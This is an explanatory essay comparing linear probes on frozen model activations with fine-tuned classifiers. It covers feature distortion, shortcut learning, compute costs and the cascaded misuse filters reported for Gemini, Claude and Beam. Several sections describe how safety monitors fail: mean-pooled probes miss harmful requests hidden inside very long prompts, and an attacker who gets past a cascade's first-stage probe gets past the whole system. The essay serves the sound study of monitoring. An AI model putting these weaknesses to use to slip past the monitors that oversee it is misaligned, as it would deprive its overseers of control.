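Stopping early would not have helped the fine-tuned network, because v rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.79 and is closest to 1 at the end. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for many inputs and features. The head would have to come close to its ideal value for the network to be right about directions missing from the training data. But a randomly initialized head starts far from that value, and moving it that far also changes the features of the training inputs so much that the network gets those inputs wrong. Under the assumptions of the proof, fine-tuning has some error on shifted data throughout training. The probe's error becomes vanishingly small relative to fine-tuning's as the pretrained features approach perfection.

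The same theory explains why fine-tuning does better on familiar data. Suppose the pretrained feature had been slightly wrong, with b = (1, 1.3), and the training data had covered both input numbers. No single value of v could then fit all the examples, so the probe would still have some error, while fine-tuning could correct b₂.

Real networks are not linear, and a change made for one input also affects others. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted images. The features of images like the training data moved farther, as the theory implies, but only by about 13%, whereas in the linear network some features do not move at all. The measurement is consistent with the explanation but is not strong evidence for it.

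### Training a probe first

The error in the example depends on where the head starts. From v = 0.9, the same calculation ends at v ≈ 0.95, and from v = 1 there is no error to correct, so neither layer changes. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend first training a linear probe on the frozen features, then using its weights as the starting head for full fine-tuning.

With real features, the probe still makes some errors, so the second stage can improve the features, but it has less to correct. On Living-17, this procedure moved the features of familiar images by 0.0011 on average, about a seventeenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy averaged 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone on both. Trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL, it scored 90.7%, against 85.1% for the probe and 82.4% for fine-tuning. Satellite images were an exception: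 on new images of North America, it scored 51.8% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.5%. The proof that the procedure avoids distortion covers only perfect features, for which a probe alone would have been enough.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested the procedure on RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the model that Uddin and colleagues used. They found that it also works because probing makes the head's weights larger. Probing can't change the features, so it uses larger weights to separate the categories. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, probing increased the overall size of the head's weights from 0.78 to 31.0. The head multiplies any change in the features by its weights, so when the weights are 40 times as large, a feature change one-fortieth the size is enough to correct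 the same error.

On RTE, LoRA moved the features by 10.6 on average when it started from a random head and by 4.6 when it started from a probe. Tomihari and Sato also prove that in a linear network, a short period of LoRA training changes the predictions in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning, apart from a scaling factor. Training few parameters therefore doesn't by itself avoid distorting the features.

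Tomihari and Sato's accuracy figures for familiar data show why a developer might want the second stage. On RTE, the probe scored 57.7%, fine-tuning 74.7% and the two-stage procedure 76.8%. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, LoRA with settings from earlier work failed to learn the task, scoring 50.9%, but it reached 94.2% when it started from a probe. For unfamiliar data, they trained on Amazon reviews and tested on opinions from other sources, including tweets and film reviews. They report that the two-stage procedure did better than either the probe or fine-tuning alone.

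A drawback of the large head weights is that they push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. Tomihari and Sato grouped the RTE predictions by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. In the worst group, the gap was 64 percentage points after the two-stage procedure and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, with the constant chosen on validation data, cut these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. The division does not change which category gets the highest score.

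### When the advantage disappears

Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes that the pretrained features are good for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that the two kinds of input differ greatly. They tested both conditions. With features from an older pretraining method, which was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat the probe on the shifted Living-17 images by 71% to 66%. With the better features, the probe had won by 82% to 78%. The first row of the table shows the effect of a small shift, where the test images were so similar to CIFAR-10 that fine-tuning kept its usual lead.

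The later paper *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) repeated several of these comparisons, and its results suggest that the conditions are hard to judge in advance. The probe again won clearly on Living-17 and DomainNet. But after training on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning won on both STL and CIFAR-10.1, with an average of 87.5% against 81.9% for the probe. Kumar and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50, had found the probe slightly ahead on STL. Evidently, the winner on a moderate shift can depend on details of pretraining and fine-tuning.

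Trivedi and colleagues also measured how similar the features were before and after fine-tuning. In the two-stage procedure, the features changed most on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on Living-17. The Living-17 images come from ImageNet, which the researchers had used to pretrain the network. The labelled training set didn't include the brown bears and polar bears, but the network had already learned from pictures like them. Freezing the model works best when the data is new to the classifier but similar to what the model saw in pretraining.

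The quality of pretrained features also limits how much a developer can gain by protecting them. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) examines this in Pythia-160M, a small language model with ten public versions that differ only in the random seed used for pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned each version on separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested whether it could combine two facts it had never seen together, such as linking a person to a country through a city.

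The worst of the ten versions answered 22.2% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. Limiting distortion by holding its activations close to their original values during fine-tuning raised its score to between 24.4% and 29.1%, depending on the layer. Giving it better features by training it to imitate the activations of a stronger version raised the score to 40.3%. No frozen version could answer any of the questions, so a probe was not an option on this task.

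### Shortcuts in the training data

Besides feature distortion, simplicity bias can also make fine-tuned models fail on new data. Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that predicts the label, even when a more complex one would be more reliable. Trivedi and colleagues studied this bias using examples that each joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the correct label, but during training the digit usually matched the label too, so a bird, for example, would usually appear with a 2.

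The researchers then tested the classifiers on photographs from STL with random digits. A classifier that had learned to read the digit would do badly, and guessing among the ten categories would score 10%.

| Digit matched the label in training | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 79.1% | 60.2% | 84.2% |
| 99% of the time | 78.6% | 36.3% | 78.1% |
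| Always | 77.0% | 27.0% | 75.5% |

When the digits in the test data still matched the labels, fine-tuning scored 98% to 99% and the probe scored 92% to 95%. A developer with only such data would have chosen the fine-tuned model, which relied on the digits.

The probe probably resisted the shortcut because its features came from pretraining on photographs, which taught the network much more about animals and vehicles than about handwriting. The probe could use only those existing features, while fine-tuning could strengthen the features for digits. If pretraining had represented the shortcut more clearly than the photograph, the probe would probably have relied on the shortcut.

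Training a probe first reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the digit matched the label at least 99% of the time, the classifier relied on the digit slightly more after the second stage than the probe had. Trivedi and colleagues tried to make the probe more robust, for instance by training it on features altered to make the task harder. This raised the accuracy of the two-stage procedure by at least two points with random digits, but made almost no difference on Living-17.

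The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure. After training on DomainNet sketches, the fine-tuned network was much less accurate than the probe on ordinary images, but more accurate on images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors (42% against 18%). No method was best on all three of accuracy, calibration and resistance to altered images.

Probes on language models can also rely on shortcuts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known case from 2023, in which Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes can fail on statements containing "not". A probe that recognised truth should handle negation, so these had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training statements.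 Freezing the model preserves its features but doesn't ensure that the probe uses the right ones.

### Evidence from language models

Few studies compare probes and fine-tuning directly on text that differs from the training data. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three ways to identify how fine-tuning has changed a model: a probe on fixed activations, a standard LoRA adapter, and DAIA, an adapter that processes the changes layer by layer. In one of three out-of-distribution settings, the probe beat both adapters, which averaged 49.4 and 52.3. It did worse than DAIA in the other two.

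Studies of fine-tuned monitors, which watch other models for misbehaviour, also differ on how well training carries over. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on one kind of misbehaviour helped mainly with that kind. After training on examples of flattery and bias, the model missed little misbehaviour in nearly every category but flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless cases. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with benefits extending to neighbouring subjects. Neither paper's results show whether a probe would have done better.

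Probes perform worse on new sources of text. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), researchers trained probes on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUROC was 0.998 on familiar data, but the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on the left-out datasets that contained both categories. The results depended much more on which dataset was left out than on the type of probe, so a good average is a poor guide to performance on a new source.

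A single held-out dataset is weak evidence that a probe will generalise. The choice of training data can matter as much as the method. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) concludes that the amount of synthetic training data a probe needs depends on how many kinds of text it has to cover, rather than on how hard each kind is. The paper also cites an earlier result in which truth probes did as well with 10 examples from each dataset as with 800. A developer with a fixed budget will usually gain more from adding kinds of text than from adding examples of the same kind.

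Changing the readout also helps. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* showed that adding a prompt helps on familiar data, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested this on unfamiliar data, using 13 safety datasets and three models. Adding an instruction after the user's message to classify it raised the AUROC of a single-token probe by up to about four points on datasets left out of training. The instruction helped even when the categories had meaningless names, but an instruction on another subject did little. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports a similar pattern for probes trained only on English or only on single messages. At the same accuracy on familiar data, probes with a prompt matched or beat ordinary last-token probes on other languages and on conversations.

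On unfamiliar data, the simple difference between two class averages can match or beat a direction learned from examples, even though the learned direction was better at detecting harmful requests with 2,000 labels. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) cites a finding by Marks and Tegmark that, within one model, probes based on class averages generalised better than logistic regression. In the study's own tests, which moved probes from one language model to another, the simple probes also matched or beat tuned logistic regression. One possible reason is that a difference between averages can't be adjusted to fit small patterns peculiar to the training set.

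The best layer to use can also depend on how much the test data differs from the pretraining data. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) tested probes at every depth of an image transformer and found that the final layers performed worse as this difference grew, while the middle layers degraded less. Kumar and colleagues used only the last layer before the output, so their results may understate how well frozen features can perform under a large shift.

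Another approach is to choose features by their role in the model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) examines how well internal features predict whether a model will answer correctly after changes such as rephrased instructions or added typing errors. Methods based on features that the model uses to compute its answer were more dependable than those based on other features, and one of them came first on 8 of 10 tests. These tests concern the model's own correctness, so they don't show which features are best for classifying topics or harmful requests.

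In all these cases the texts change and the model stays the same. Updating a model can also shift its activations for the same text, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) discusses.

### A short request in a very long prompt

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini failed for a different reason. Their features were adequate, but the method of combining them stopped working when the text length changed. The researchers trained the probes on short requests and a few conversations, set the thresholds on short requests, and then tested on prompts that contained a harmful request among large amounts of ordinary program code. Harmless prompts of the same type averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To keep the test fair, the researchers removed every long prompt whose request also appeared in the training data, which left 436 of 2,147.

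One study compared several probes with versions of Gemini given written instructions to classify the prompt. All the figures are error rates, so lower is better.

| Classifier | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
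| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum over windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Probe with a maximum over single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with instructions | 55.4% | 0.2% | 11.4% |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed almost every long harmful prompt, although it caught 86% of the short ones. Averaging can already hide an attack in 1,000 tokens, and the problem grows with length. With the same scores as in the earlier example, +5 for each of k harmful tokens and −2 for the rest of the n tokens, the mean is:

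mean = −2 + 7 × k/n

The mean is above zero only if the request makes up more than two-sevenths of the prompt. That takes 58 harmful tokens in a prompt of 200 tokens, and more than 257,000 in a prompt of 900,000. In the longer prompt, a request of 100 tokens raises the mean only from −2 to −1.9992, far too little to cross a threshold chosen for short prompts.

An attention probe should be better at this because it learns which tokens deserve the most weight, but the weight on those tokens still shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The probe computes an importance score for each token, raises e to the power of that score, and divides by the total for all tokens so that the weights add up to 1. Each additional token increases that total. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have a score of 5 and all the others have 0. Each harmful token then gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight as an ordinary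 one. The ten together receive 60% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 0.2% in a prompt of 900,000. The probe was trained on short prompts, which didn't require a larger difference in scores.

A probe can keep the highest average score from any short window of tokens, so that the rest of a long prompt doesn't dilute the signal from a harmful passage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced this method for probes, and Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention. They used ten-token windows, so a harmful passage shares attention weight with at most nine neighbouring tokens, however long the prompt is. Their probe, trained only on short data, missed 3.0% of the long harmful prompts.

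A maximum is also more likely to cause a false alarm as the text gets longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would cause one 59% of the time. One of the single-token designs that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging scores within a window reduces the risk, because several neighbouring tokens must score highly together.

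The first two rows of the table are the most informative about frozen features. Kramár and colleagues trained both linear probes with mean pooling. For the second, they changed only how they combined the token scores after training, and misses on long prompts fell from 99.1% to 1.7%. The frozen activations already contained the evidence, so this was a readout gap. The second probe was still a poor filter, because it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless conversations about computer security.

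Training on long prompts also solved the problem, with 1.3% missed, but at 22 times the training cost. The window probe came close without that expense. However, it missed 26% of the harmful conversations that developed over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

These results do not show how a fine-tuned model would have done, because the Gemini classifiers in the comparison were given only written instructions and were not trained for the task. A fine-tuned classifier that averaged its activations over the whole prompt would face the same dilution, although training could make the harmful tokens stand out more. One that used only the last token's activations would depend on the model's attention to carry evidence of harm to that token. Flash Lite missed 55% of the long harmful prompts, which suggests that attention can also fail to do this.

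### A better design or a luckier start

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points (seeds) and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Compared with a typical seed, the chosen one reduced their weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 0.3 points for the median design. Two of the ten designs accounted for about 70% of the total improvement, and for one design the chosen seed did slightly worse than the typical one.

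Changing the design made a larger difference, reducing the error from 6.4% for the linear probe with mean pooling to about 2.5% for the best design. A developer with limited time should therefore try other ways of pooling before training many copies of the same probe.

The seeds could have helped more if the researchers had known which were good. Choosing seeds with the test data would have reduced the error by about 2.1 points on average. The validation data contained no long prompts, conversations or jailbreaks, so it gave little information about which seeds would handle those. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might recover some of the difference.

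They repeated the comparison on public datasets with the open model Gemma-2 9B, this time taking the training and test data from the same source. The ordinary attention probe, which had missed 88% of the long harmful prompts, now had the highest median AUROC, at 0.983. Their linear probe reached 0.815, but a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.951 on the same datasets. The researchers attribute the difference to training settings they had chosen for much larger probes. If the same settings also weakened the linear probe in the cyberattack study, a better design helped there by somewhat less than 3.9 points.

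## What each method costs to train and to run

A probe costs much less to train than a fine-tuned model. It also adds very little to running costs if the large model is already processing the text for another purpose, such as answering a user. Otherwise the developer must also pay to run the large model, and a small fine-tuned model may be cheaper.

### Counting the operations

A model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. This ignores a part of attention that takes more computation as the text gets longer. Fine-tuning also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations per weight, two to carry the error back to the layer below and two to find the correction to the weight. Fine-tuning therefore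 takes about 6N operations per token in total.

Fine-tuning usually goes through the training data more than once. Three passes, or epochs, take 18N operations per token, while extracting frozen features takes one forward pass, or 2N. Full fine-tuning for three epochs therefore takes about nine times as much computation as extracting the features.

The next table applies this to OLMo-2-7B (7.3 billion parameters) and a training set of 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each. The probe uses one averaged activation per text.

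| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Extracting features, one pass | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Training one linear probe, 100 epochs | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| LoRA, three epochs | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Full fine-tuning, three epochs | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |

Training the probe takes about a millionth of the computation of extracting its features. LoRA saves only a third of the computation of full fine-tuning, although it trains less than a thousandth as many parameters. It doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, but it still has to backpropagate through them, which leaves about 4N operations per token. Its larger saving is in memory, because training software usually stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts.

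The difference grows when a developer experiments. Trying five learning rates means fine-tuning five times, which takes 45 times as much compute as one feature extraction. The activations saved from that extraction can be used to train any number of probes, with different settings or for different tasks. A fine-tuned model can also have several outputs, but adding a category later usually means training it again.

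### Is the large model already running?

A linear probe on one layer of OLMo-2-7B needs about 8,200 operations per token, compared with 14.6 billion for the model. If the model is already answering the user, the probe adds less than a millionth to the computation. A fully fine-tuned copy of the model would double the computation, because the copy has different weights and has to process the text separately.

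If nobody needs the large model's answer, running it only for a probe can take more compute than running a smaller fine-tuned model. Suppose a company wants to sort its archive of customer letters, and can either put a probe on a frozen model with 27 billion parameters or fine-tune one with 4 billion. The frozen model needs 54 billion operations per token and the fine-tuned one needs 8 billion. If the probe reads a middle layer, stopping the frozen model there would roughly halve its operations, but it would still need more than three times as many as the fine-tuned model.

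Fine-tuning the small model for three epochs on 10,000 training texts takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, somewhat more than the 1.1 × 10¹⁷ needed to extract features from the same texts with the larger model. The small model then saves 46 billion operations on each token the company classifies, so it makes up the difference after about 780,000 tokens, or 3,900 letters. Even when the models are the same size, an elaborate readout can take more computation than fine-tuning. The closed-form method of Uddin and colleagues, for example, takes 17 passes for each prediction.

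### Probes and fine-tuned models on the same 70,000 prompts

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares several of these options. Anthropic had been guarding its chatbots with separate language models fine-tuned to recognise dangerous requests. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, added about 25% to the computation. The researchers wanted to know how much of this computation they could save by reusing the guarded model's activations.

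All the classifiers were trained on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. The tests used about 6,500 other harmful prompts, including 2,500 from people who had tried to get past an earlier set of safeguards. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous. The main measure was a version of AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which gives more weight to the low rates that a working filter needs.

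The researchers tested three linear probes on the largest model, which they call XL:

- The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt.
- The moving-average probe uses the same training method, but scores each token and keeps a running average in which the newest score counts for half. Its output is the highest value this average reaches. Token scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0 give running averages of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so the output is 0.75.
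- The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the last token.

A fourth method retrained a copy of XL's last layer to complete the added text with "harmful" or "not", and kept the earlier layers frozen. The chatbot still uses the original last layer, so its answers don't change. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned XL itself and four smaller models.

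| Classifier | Extra computation, as a share of XL | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1%* | worse than XS |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1%* | between S and M |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between S and M |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | about the same as L |
| XS, fine-tuned | 0.6% | |
| S, fine-tuned | 2% | |
| M, fine-tuned | 9% | |
| L, fine-tuned | 25% | |
| XL, fine-tuned | 100% | best |

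The compute figures marked with an asterisk are only illustrative, because the true values depend on details of XL that Anthropic keeps confidential. The other figures are approximate. Even so, a linear probe or a single layer must take much less computation than a separate language model of any useful size.

The two better probes performed at least as well as a fine-tuned model that uses 2% of XL's compute. The moving-average probe saves much of that compute. The suffix probe has to run XL on the added question, so its estimated compute is higher than that of S, and it has little or no advantage over a small fine-tuned model. The added question also delays the chatbot's answer, as it does for the retrained layer, whereas a small separate classifier can run in parallel.

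Retraining one layer gave the best balance between compute and accuracy. It slightly outperformed L, which uses about a quarter of XL's compute, and came close to the fully fine-tuned XL. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead made no clear difference. On data like the training set, the partly retrained classifiers had much higher losses than fully fine-tuned models that did equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's features helped with unfamiliar prompts in a way that was not visible on the training data.

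This comparison is a fair test of frozen features because the fine-tuned models were trained on the same prompts. However, the small models might have done better with more pretraining or with training to imitate a larger model. The human testers had attacked a different system, without access to these classifiers, so a probe could do worse against people trying to defeat it directly.

### Passing on only the suspicious cases

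A developer doesn't have to choose between a cheap classifier and an accurate one. In a cascade, the cheap classifier examines every input and passes some of them to the expensive one. If it passes on a fraction f, the cost per input is:

total cost = cost of the first classifier + f × cost of the second

If the moving-average probe screens prompts for the fine-tuned XL and passes on 5% of them, the two together would use 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the computation needed to run XL on every prompt. Harmful requests are rare, so the fraction passed on depends almost entirely on how many harmless ones the probe flags. These false alarms use computation but don't inconvenience the user, provided the second classifier clears them. The threshold can therefore be much lower than for a probe that blocks requests itself.

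In Anthropic's tests, the best cascades cut the cost of running XL on every prompt by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than XL alone, because the two classifiers made different mistakes and the first stage removed more of XL's false alarms than of its correct detections. However, the second classifier never examines a harmful request that the first one clears, so an attacker who learns to get past the probe gets past the whole system.

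### A probe in Anthropic's production filter

Anthropic built its next filter around such a cascade, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The filter examines the chatbot's answers together with the requests, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that uses activations from every layer of the chatbot to score each token of the answer as the chatbot writes it.

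The researchers use Google's open Gemma 3 models as an example. They calculate that a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers per layer, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But the researchers assume too few layers and too few numbers per layer. Google's configuration file for the larger model lists 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each. With those figures, the probe takes about 667,000 operations per token, and the separate classifier still takes about 12,000 times as many.

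Each label applies to a whole exchange, but an exchange labelled harmful may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training on every token would push up the scores of those sentences too. To avoid this, the researchers average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, then weight each token's training error by e raised to the power of its averaged score. If an exchange had just two averaged scores, +2 and −2, the first would get 98% of the weight. Low scores at the harmless start of a harmful exchange therefore add almost nothing to the training error, while a high score in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

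The researchers compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on an internal model about a third of its size. They set all three to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, the probe outperformed the smaller classifier and almost matched the one based on Haiku. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attempts when it used all layers, and more when it used fewer. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

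Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two fine-tuned classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses complementary signals. But the probe differed from the fine-tuned classifiers in both its method and the model it read, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The researchers also chose the weights for the average using the test data, though equal weights did almost as well.

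In the production system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines both their scores. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the fine-tuned classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

| System | Cost relative to the earlier filter | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
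|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filter | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for requests and answers | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and fine-tuned classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The table lets us estimate how much compute the probe saved. In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier used 77% of the compute and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The second classifier therefore used 6.4% as much compute as the earlier filter. Reducing its traffic from 10% to 5.5% lowers this to 3.5%, the figure reported for the final system. The probe uses too little compute to affect the total.

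The final system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the second row. The probe accounts for only an eightfold reduction, and newer models and more efficient software had already cut the main classifier's compute by a factor of three. The evidence that the system protects better is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute, because the last row is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. The system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe.

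The 3.5% is a share of the earlier filter's computation, not the chatbot's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the earlier filter's overhead at 23.7% of the chatbot's computation. 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, in line with the company's estimate of roughly 1% for the new system if applied to Claude Opus 4.

### Gemini's cascade and a prompted rival

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, the probe can also flag a request on its own. It passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends only those in between to a Gemini model with written instructions.

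The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. In another comparison, Kramár and colleagues passed 8% of requests to Flash and got a lower error than with the probe or Flash alone. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, with an error of 2.64% compared with 2.04% for Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

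As in the tests on long prompts, the researchers trained the probe for the task but gave Flash only written instructions. They tried eight other prompts for the Gemini classifiers, none of which helped significantly, but did not fine-tune Flash or a smaller Gemini model. Their results therefore support using a probe over prompting a general model, but they don't show that a probe would match a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning can beat prompting, as it did when Parchiev and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to judge whether a document could answer a question.

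A prompted classifier needs no labelled training data, and a developer can change what it looks for by rewriting the instructions. OpenAI combines the two approaches to monitor the use of AI agents inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of that system, followed by a model-based reviewer.

### A larger probe for long coding sessions

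Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI report a much larger advantage over prompted models in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe to detect when Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, helps with cyberattacks during long sessions of using software tools. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. It reads one layer, compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, and uses a small recurrent network to combine these with a memory of earlier tokens.

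The researchers split each session into chunks of one request, action or explanation. They compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model that received each chunk with the preceding text and a written policy. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. On the test data, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%.

The difference is much smaller for whole sessions:

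| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged, from another dataset | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's main advantage is locating the harm within a session, which matters if the developer wants to interrupt one action and let the rest continue. It helps much less if the developer only needs to identify suspicious sessions for later review, though its lead on whole sessions was larger, at 80.2% against 64.9%, with a stricter threshold set to flag 1% of harmless sessions. For single requests outside a long session, Kimi K3 and two other prompted models did slightly better than the probe at low false positive rates.

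Here too, a trained probe was compared with a prompted model, Kimi K3. This time the probe was trained on more than a million labelled chunks. The labels also favour the probe, because a language model produced both the training and test labels by working through a series of policy questions for each chunk. The probe had therefore learned to reproduce this procedure's judgements, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy and one attempt per chunk. A model fine-tuned on the same chunks would have been a stronger competitor.

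The overhead of a probe also depends on where it runs. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs) with 64 simultaneous users and held back each piece of text until the probe had scored it. Running the probe on a fifth GPU reduced total output by 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because the system used 25% more GPUs. Running the probe on one of the original four reduced total output by 4.8% and increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

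The probe adds very few operations compared with running Beam. It has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam uses 23 billion for each token, about 66,000 times as many. The 4.8% loss comes from the work around the calculation, such as scheduling the probe and waiting for its scores, so estimates based only on operation counts can be far too low.

### Asking the model that has just answered

A prompted classifier can also reuse the chatbot's computation. While a model processes a conversation, it caches intermediate results from its attention steps so it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. If the developer adds a question at the end of the conversation, the model needs to process only the question and write a short reply. A 100-token question after a 10,000-token conversation adds about 1% more tokens.

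Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety, and it reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

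These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they can't be compared directly with the probes' detection rates. Self-assessment takes more computation than a linear probe, but it needs no labelled examples and gives a reason a reviewer can read. A developer can also combine the two methods by adding a question and training a probe on the resulting activation. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* recommends this combination when there is computation to spare, partly because it needs fewer labels.

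### Costs that the operation counts leave out

Training a probe requires access to the model's activations. A developer who uses a model through a company's online service normally receives only text, so they can't train a probe, however little compute it would take. They can still use a text classifier, which can examine the output of any model.

Running a probe in production takes more than access to the weights, because most software for reading activations is designed for research. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) explains why this software doesn't work in programs that serve many users at once. To use the hardware efficiently, these programs process tokens from many conversations together and change the mixture at every step, so a probe needs extra software to match each activation to its user. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the obvious place to read some models' activations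 contains only the output of the feed-forward step, before it is added to the running sum. A probe trained on the full sum would receive the wrong numbers without any error message.

Khatri wrote an open-source library to handle this, but its vLLM version is experimental. It supports one release series of vLLM, has been validated only with a single worker process, and cannot use an optimisation that replays recorded GPU operations. On a laptop processor, a small neural-network probe took about 0.16 milliseconds per activation. Eight probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time that GPT-2, a small older model, took to generate a token. The share could be larger on a GPU, where the model runs much faster, but Khatri had not measured it.

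Very large models make the engineering harder. The interpretability company Goodfire had to modify a serving program to collect activations from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking, as its *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes.

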